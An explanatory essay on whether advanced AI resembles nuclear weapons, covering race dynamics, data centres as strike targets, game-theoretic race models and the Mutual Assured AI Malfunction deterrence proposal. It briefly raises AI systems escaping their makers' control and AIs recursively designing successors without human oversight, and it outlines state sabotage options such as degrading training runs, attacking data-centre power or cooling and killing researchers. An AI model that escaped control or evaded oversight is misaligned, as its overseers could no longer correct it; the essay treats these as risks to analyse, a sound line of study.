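# Nuclear analogies for advanced AI: sudden shifts of power, data centres as military assets, and the pressure to strike a rival first

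## What is being compared, and the nuclear ideas the comparison borrows

Strategists and AI researchers often compare advanced artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons. Many of them expect AI to shift power between states, perhaps very fast, and the atomic bomb is the obvious modern example of a technology that did this. They borrow nuclear-age ideas about monopoly, deterrence, surprise attack and the control of dangerous materials.

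Much of this writing is about a situation in which one nuclear-armed state learns that another is close to building AI so capable that the first state's army, economy and perhaps nuclear weapons would no longer protect it. The first state can wait, bargain, try to catch up, or attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), casts the United States as the leading state and China as the trailing one. It examines an argument that starts from the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had such AI, meaning that either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.

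The trailing state would also know where to strike. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page by a research group that tracks AI computing, follows a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia through commercial-style satellite images and public announcements. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023. The analysts inferred that one building was running by June 2025, partly from the smears of colour that spinning cooling fans leave in an image. In May 2026 they judged a second building operational, partly because cars were parked in front of it. American sites are even easier to find. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that companies announce many of them and that Google publishes a directory of its own.

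### Four comparisons

People who liken AI to nuclear weapons can mean four quite different things, and the practical advice changes with the meaning.

One comparison treats AI as a weapon that a single state holds, as the United States alone held atomic bombs between 1945, when it first used them, and 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two sizes of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel those deterrents as well. If the comparison with 1945 held in this stronger sense, a state would have reason to accept almost any loss or risk to get there first or to stop a rival from doing so.

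A different comparison is with the Cold War standoff, in which each superpower could destroy the other and neither could gain by starting a war. If AI rivalry worked like this, pulling ahead would give competitors much less advantage than they hope. The danger would be any development that weakened one side's ability to retaliate.

Some writers instead compare an AI project to an unfinished weapons programme, which a rival may bomb before it produces anything. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined in by striking Iranian nuclear facilities. In this comparison, a large data centre is the equivalent of an enrichment plant, and the rival has limited time to act, because an attack that would work this year may be useless or suicidal once the project succeeds. But neither China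 nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with at the time, whereas the United States has thousands, so a state that bombed an American data centre would be attacking a country able to destroy it.

The remaining comparison, made by Hendrycks and his co-authors, is between AI chips and uranium. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which is scarce enough to count. SIPRI (2026), the yearbook summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts world stocks at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of plutonium. If the comparison holds, governments could control who builds dangerous AI by tracking chips, inspecting the places that use them and blocking their export. Hendrycks and his co-authors intend these controls mainly for terrorist groups and small pariah states, rather than China.

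Chips do have a choke point, because one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips inside America's AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But governments also treat chips as merchandise, and nobody treats weapons-grade uranium that way. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering licence applications, case by case, to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips to be sold to China.

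These comparisons conflict. The monopoly of 1945 suggests that states should race, the standoff suggests that winning may not matter much, and the bombed programme suggests that racing could bring on an attack. It is also easy to switch between them without noticing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, names its proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War standoff, but the mechanism is sabotage of an unfinished project. A state would risk sabotage for building advanced AI, whereas in the Cold War it risked destruction if it attacked.

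### The nuclear terms

Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. It depends on weapons that survive the first blow, so states hide them in submarines, move them on trucks or spread them over many hardened silos. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that China has missiles in three new silo fields, a missile submarine on near-continuous patrol that may carry nuclear warheads, and an early-warning system still in development. They interpret the deployment of a few warheads on these forces, once paired with early warning, as an effort to strengthen China's second-strike capability.

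When two states both have this capability, each can destroy the other even after being attacked first. This is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). The United States and the Soviet Union were in this condition for much of the Cold War. It follows from the forces each side has, whether or not the two governments like it or have signed anything. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States and Russia still own about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 on missiles at high alert.

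A disarming first strike would let the attacker escape MAD by destroying or disabling the rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 illustrates how hard that is. SIPRI reports damage to 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, a remarkable result for about a hundred smuggled drones. But Russia kept its missiles and submarines, so the raid came nowhere near disarming it. The worry is that AI might make such a strike possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, record fears that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived. They add that such fears could make states quick to strike in a crisis even if they were unfounded.

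A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to attack. Bertrand Russell, whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite, proposed a preventive attack when he argued for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise. Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers for most of the 1950s, reportedly described a pre-emptive one, telling a government adviser that he would hit Soviet airfields if he saw planes massing there for a raid.

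Under these definitions, bombing a data centre to stop an AI project would normally be preventive, because no attack is imminent. The label fits less well if the trailing state believes that the finished system would defeat it within days. Completing the project would then look almost the same as launching an attack, and the trailing state's leaders would probably call their own strike pre-emptive. Preventive attacks arise from the commitment problem, which is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later.

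### The AI terms, and why they lead to buildings

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Although neither definition involves weapons, such systems matter strategically because of what they could invent and because they might create a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

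How quickly AGI might turn into superintelligence matters a great deal here. Rendall and colleagues describe a feedback loop that would make the transition fast, in which AI systems help with AI engineering and research, producing better AI systems that help more with the next round. The same loop could extend to chip design and manufacturing. Such rapid, self-reinforcing progress is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do inside AI companies. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

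If the sceptics are right, a country that is a year behind its rival has time to copy, spy and adapt. In an intelligence explosion, a one-year lead could equal what used to be decades of progress in military technology. Most of the pressure to strike early comes from taking this possibility seriously.

Advanced AI depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run it, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Analysts count compute in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Training a large model spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. Short, fast connections make this much easier, so developers pack the chips together and then need as much electricity as a city at one site.

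The result is a fairly short list of enormous sites. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts it at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, more than enough power for a city the size of San Diego. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, comes next in compute, with about a million. The Huawei complex at Horinger has 81,000, roughly an eighteenth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

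In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. That is highly concentrated for a global industry, but AI is still spread across far more than five or ten buildings, with over half of the compute outside these sites.

### Who leads and who trails in late 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

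The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. It counts chips by location rather than ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

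Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. American sales policy could narrow the gap faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that buying three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

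Nuclear weapons are distributed very differently. These are SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling, which the usable stockpile excludes.

| State | Total warheads | Usable stockpile | Deployed with forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 370 | 290 | 280 |
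| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | none or negligible |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | none or negligible |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | none or negligible |

Seven of these nine states have little frontier AI of their own. About 18 per cent of compute lies outside America and China, and the seven share it with non-nuclear countries such as Malaysia, which hosts some very large sites. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes France's Mistral as really the only European AI company, with its best model 114th on a public ranking. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. Russia has more warheads than any other country but no AI developer near the frontier.

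So "the trailing state" covers at least two situations. Most of the literature is about China, which is second in AI and could hope to catch up. Its nuclear arsenal is growing but is still about a sixth the size of America's usable arsenal. Russia has 4,400 usable warheads but almost no prospect of catching up in AI on its own.

### The positions

Advocates of racing for the lead expect the first state to reach AGI or superintelligence to gain a commanding advantage. A US congressional commission sided with them in 2024, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead want states to deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and the legal think tank LawAI focus on existing nuclear deterrence.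 Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear state. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to choose restraint and resilience, which means making it a priority to avoid strategic disaster and building systems that can withstand whatever advanced AI brings, whoever reaches AGI first.

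## The view that the first state to superintelligence would hold a monopoly like America's in 1945

The fullest case for racing is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected that AI systems could do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. He thought the company that built such a system could run millions of copies on chips it already owned, and that these copies could fit a decade of improvement in AI methods into a year or less.

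Automated research could turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose that two countries are on the same path, six months apart, and that automating research makes progress ten times faster. By the time the trailing country automates its research, the leader has had six months at the new speed, worth five years at the old one. Although the trailing country is still only six months behind by the calendar, the leader may have used those months to design new weapons or break into its rival's networks.

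Aschenbrenner illustrated the military value of such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better sensors, aircraft and guided bombs routed a large Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage over any army, and perhaps over a nuclear arsenal too. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a related case later in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing, quotes his call for democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority".

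That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would have offered AI and data centre companies multiyear government contracts and given their orders the Pentagon's top priority rating. President Trump also wants the United States to win the race, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his government has left most of the work to companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms he offered technology executives in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

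As Katzke and Futerman point out, the argument only works if progress is very fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up.

### How fast AI is improving

The most striking recent evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Its chief scientist published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to propose loss as a yardstick for limits that AI companies could share. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

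Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, then fitted a line with one bend to these data. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.70 to 0.68. Loss would take nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

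That could be the start of an intelligence explosion, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may have fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used the computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations need to be more convincing than this one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's explanation quite well. If OpenAI was catching up, the current rate of improvement will not last.

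Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. METR finds no break in trend on two broader indexes of overall capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

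Those indexes did speed up earlier. Epoch AI finds that three of its four measures accelerated around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still receiving new posts in late 2026) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The new reasoning training may have caused both speedups, with little help from automated AI researchers. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in the skills that AI research needs, and growing difficulty in measuring them.

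AI is clearly improving faster than it did in 2023, but the case for racing also requires that the speed-up feed on itself and that the gap between countries widen. A few one-off improvements that arrived close together would, for a while, produce the same curves as a speed-up that feeds on itself. A record of American companies' models cannot show whether the gap between countries is widening.

### From an idea to a weapon

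Even a real intelligence explosion would begin with ideas, and turning ideas into military equipment takes time. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin's design for the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in July 2015. Better engineers would have saved some of those years, but much of the time went on test flights, factories, suppliers, budgets and training. A superintelligence would still have to wait for metal fatigue tests and pilot training.

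The atomic bomb was slow to become a usable force. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, who worked from declassified records, found that the United States had only 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored unassembled, and 39 people needed about two days to put one together. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them.

Software is the exception, because a cyberattack needs no factory and a state could launch one soon after an AI system discovered the necessary flaws. The racers' claim is therefore more plausible for a sudden attack on networks than for new submarines or missile defences. If superiority depended on hardware, the rival would have time to see it being built and respond by copying it, hiding its own forces or attacking.

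### What the American monopoly obtained

In September 1945, James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London hoping the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, jokingly asked whether Byrnes had one in his pocket. The conference ended without agreement.

America's nuclear monopoly also brought little obedience from Moscow over the next four years. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its grip on Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. In July the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months.

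Two events in 1946 make a better case for the bomb's influence. Soviet troops left northern Iran that May, and later that year Moscow stopped pressing Turkey for bases on the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum about Iran, but historians have found no trace of one. Iran had also promised the Soviets an oil concession. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concluded that the American monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened.

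The United States could not keep its monopoly either. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. Spies in the Manhattan Project supplied a design, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but their government never did.

Political scientists disagree about whether this weak return is typical. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), argue that it is. They examined about 200 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour, and found that nuclear-armed states did not get their way more often than others. They think this is because nuclear weapons are good for defending what a state already has but poor for taking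 things. Using them over a limited dispute would do the state so much political and other harm that the target doubts the threat.

Matthew Kroenig reaches the opposite conclusion about nuclear superiority. In a 2013 study of 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, he found that the side with more warheads was more likely to achieve its aims. He argues that both sides in such a crisis risk war, and that the side that would suffer less can accept more of that risk. Both studies have limits. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of explicit threats leaves out states that gave way before anyone threatened them. Kroenig's sample is small, and a state may count as "winning" a crisis only because it kept what it had.

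Sechser and Fuhrmann are more convincing than Kroenig about 1945 to 1949, because Kroenig's crises all came later, when both sides had the bomb. But their explanation may not apply to superintelligence. If a state could switch off a rival's power grid or disable its missiles without killing millions of people, the rival would have less reason to doubt the state's threats. The history is strong evidence that owning a terrible weapon is not enough to make others obey. It does not show what a state could obtain if it could disarm its rivals, because the United States never had that ability.

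### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two main premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their survival. They object that a rival that believes this has every reason to stop the project.

If a nuclear-armed state expected a rival's AI to remove its second-strike capability, then waiting would mean living at the rival's mercy. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by cyber or conventional means, might look safer, especially if the attacker thought that the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman can think of only three ways for the leader to escape this danger:

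- The rival has not noticed what superintelligence would mean. But then it is not racing either, and the leader has little reason to race.
- The leader keeps its progress secret. This seems unlikely for a project with such visible buildings and power demands.
- The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning, and so prefers competing to attacking. That requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

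The leader loses its advantage if spies can steal the model. But if tight security keeps them out, the rival loses its peaceful means of catching up, and a project concentrated in a few guarded sites is easier to bomb.

Winning the race would also be dangerous. An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the case for racing assumes very fast progress, which would leave them little time to learn how to control it. If they did keep control, a few people would hold overwhelming power over their own country as well as its enemies, which weakens the argument for racing to protect democracy.

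Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back therefore has the higher expected value whenever a state thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

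That bar is very low because of the numbers used. Another example from Katzke and Futerman leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds it if they do not. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it.

### A RAND model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice more generally in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still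 comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. It stands for shared disasters, such as losing control of AI or a war between great powers. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own choice | If the rival stays at baseline | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

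If the rival accelerates, both countries face c anyway, so a country might as well accelerate too and improve its odds. If the rival stays at baseline, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating but brings on c. When the gain is larger than c, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if neither accelerated. When c is larger than the gain, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing.

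Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 24. If c is 10, a country gets 74 by accelerating against a restrained rival and 60 by holding back, so both accelerate and end up with 50 each. If c is 40, accelerating alone yields only 44, so neither wants to be the first to break a truce. But holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds 24/40, or 60 per cent, which is a good deal higher than the threshold under Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

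The deciding assumption is the size of the shared danger, c, compared with the gap between coming first and coming second, A − B. Racers think second place would be a disaster, so for them A − B is enormous. Abraham and colleagues treat c as independent of that gap and list this among the model's limitations. The Manhattan Trap in effect claims that the two rise together, because a bigger prize gives the loser more reason to start a war. If c is always a fixed fraction of A − B, the size of the prize doesn't affect the comparison. With x = 0.2, racing then dominates only if that fraction is below 30 per cent.

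Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace and keep it until AGI arrives, with ordinary AI yielding some return in each round before then. When AGI is unlikely in any given round, those returns matter most, and restraint can last if its returns are slightly higher than those from accelerating alone. In the example with c = 10, restraint's advantage would have to be at least 0.7 per round if the chance of AGI were 5 per cent, and 14 if it were 50 per cent. So if governments come to believe that AGI is near, a truce that was holding may stop being worth keeping.

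A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models countries that can attack each other's progress. In the simplest version of the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

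### The racers' reply

A state can accept nearly all of this mathematics and still race. In every version of the RAND model, racing is the best answer to a rival who races, so restraint requires knowing what the rival is doing. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI. That looks harder in 2026 than it did in 2024, since companies use the same kinds of chips to develop their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers. The Star reports that Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

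Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence, though American leaders fear that it is. If that judgement is right, an American sprint could push China into the race. Supporters of racing answer that China could change course quickly and that the United States might find out too late.

Aschenbrenner's main reply was that a lead allows a country to be cautious. With a lead of two years rather than two months, it can stop for six months when its AI behaves strangely. He also wanted the United States to negotiate with China once the American lead was beyond doubt. It would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for joint controls on who else could build such systems.

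The offer runs into the commitment problem, because China would have to trust a promise that the United States would soon be strong enough to break. The plan to pause is also difficult, because a lead long enough to allow six months of caution gives the rival six months in which it knows it is losing and can still attack. Racers therefore need some other reason for the rival not to attack, and the most obvious one is the nuclear arsenal that the United States already has.

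## The view that threats to data centres can deter a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain an unbeatable lead. They also thought that fear of sabotage could discourage states from trying for such a lead at all. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

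In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that summarises the paper, Hendrycks (2025) argues that the rival would have two separate reasons to interfere. The leading state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it could keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. So a government that dismisses warnings about runaway AI would still have a reason to act.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) focus on what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Both dangers would peak at about that time, because a short lead could widen fastest and people would have the least oversight.

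Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are far easier to sabotage than to defend. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. In September 2025 they described security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. They also thought a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. The leading state could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with money, time and people that it would otherwise use in the race.

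Staffing is another weak point. Hendrycks opposes a Manhattan Project for AI partly because many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. A project that excluded both groups would lose much of its talent.

### From spying to missiles

Under MAIM, a state would start by spying on its rival's AI project to learn how far it had got. It could then use hackers or insiders to degrade a training run covertly, so that weeks of expensive computation produced a worse model and the developers might blame their own mistakes. If that was not enough, it could openly attack the cooling systems of data centres or the power plants that supply them, first with cyberattacks and eventually with physical weapons. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

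IAPS adds intermediate and final steps. China might secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections, or it might assassinate leading researchers. At the extreme, it could explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, and the electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country. IAPS thinks China is much less likely to use the more violent methods.

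On this escalation ladder, a state begins with a small act of sabotage, which is supposed to show that it is serious and leave time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile. Its rival should also learn roughly which activities provoke a response, even if the two governments never agreed on a list.

### Keeping the data centres exposed

Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM is already emerging but could easily go wrong, so they propose measures to make it more stable. States would discuss in advance which projects they find intolerable and how they might respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

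They would also let rivals see more of what happens inside. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system could inspect a developer's code and report only yes or no on whether the developer had kept to the rules, so the inspecting country would not learn how the model works. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept such inspections only under pressure, which they think the threat of sabotage could provide.

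One odd recommendation is to leave AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Security specialists grade AI developers on a five-level scale, and level 5 means protection against the most capable states. Hendrycks thinks it is much more important to reach level 3 or 4, which would protect models from terrorists and disloyal employees. IAPS argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want developers to reach level 5. Below that level, foreign spies could see what a project was doing, and cyberattacks would work well enough to make missiles unnecessary.

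Developers would then need security strong enough to keep out well-funded criminals but weak enough to let in a foreign intelligence agency. That range is narrow, and AI is making criminals better at hacking. The deliberate weakness would also be hard for a company to explain to its shareholders, or a president to voters.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of how states will behave and does not call for attacks on data centres. IAPS points out that the paper also recommends that states try to make MAIM more stable and more likely. A commenter under Hendrycks's post complained that the paper presented what its authors wanted as inevitable.

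The paper's description is hard to separate from its recommendation, because a government that keeps its data centres exposed and plans attacks on its rival's helps create the situation the paper predicts. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs designing their successors without human involvement. They support the threat of attack, and in that case they would support carrying it out, but they are not urging an attack on any existing project.

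### Punishment and denial

Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from MAD in almost every part.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | The attacker's cities and economy | The rival's AI project |
| When a state carries it out | After a nuclear attack has begun | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What the target loses | Perhaps most of its people and industry | Equipment, money, and months or years of progress |
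| What the state carrying it out risks | Little more, because the first attack has already ruined it | Everything, if the target responds with a major war |
| How the threat deters | Punishment | Denial of success |

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a country that retaliates cannot save itself, but it has little left to lose. A country that carries out sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has much more to lose, because it is still intact. The sabotage is not suicidal in itself, since the target can survive the loss of a data centre, but the target could retaliate.

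The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains from an action even if it succeeded, while denial makes success unlikely. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is almost pure punishment, since neither superpower could stop the other's missiles. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on denial, because a state has no reason to make a bid for dominance that its rivals will ruin.

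Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to the leading state, the project costs 5, and rivals have a probability s of stopping it. The expected gain from trying is 100(1 − s) − 5, which is positive only while s is below 95 per cent, so rivals have to be almost certain of success to deter the attempt. If rivals also impose a punishment of 400 whenever they stop the project, the expected gain becomes 100(1 − s) − 5 − 400s, which turns negative once s passes 19 per cent. Nuclear deterrence can therefore survive a lot of doubt about whether the other side would retaliate, far more than a threat that only denies success can.

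RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a version of this problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well keep going and hope to get away with it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. It might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones, such as a recursion. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know how determined it was.

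Their better answer is that a state could avoid sabotage without giving up AI, by continuing at a pace its rivals can tolerate. If that option is worth 40 in the example above, a bid for dominance is worthwhile only when s is below 55 per cent. Rivals can reach 55 per cent much more easily than 95 per cent, but deterrence then depends on both sides believing that the slower path is open. If the leading state suspects that its rival will use the slowdown to catch up and then race ahead, the slower path is worth much less than 40.

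### Would anyone carry out the threat?

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, April 2025) lists seven conditions that make MAD effective. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will probably survive, and they will probably get through. Governments rarely lose control of nuclear weapons, and everyone understands all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly fails on red lines, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they doubt that it meets the other three conditions.

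Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is being judged by the wrong standard. A state that sabotages an AI project is not retaliating, so it doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. They also argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if that state couldn't identify the saboteur. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they call pre-emption, although most such attacks are preventive in the usual sense.

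They are right about retaliation, and the risk of losing control of AI is more a motive for sabotage than an obstacle to it. But a state would still need to see what its rival is doing, know when to act, and have an attack that works. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) both doubt that states could do the first two. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that poor visibility and uncertainty about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

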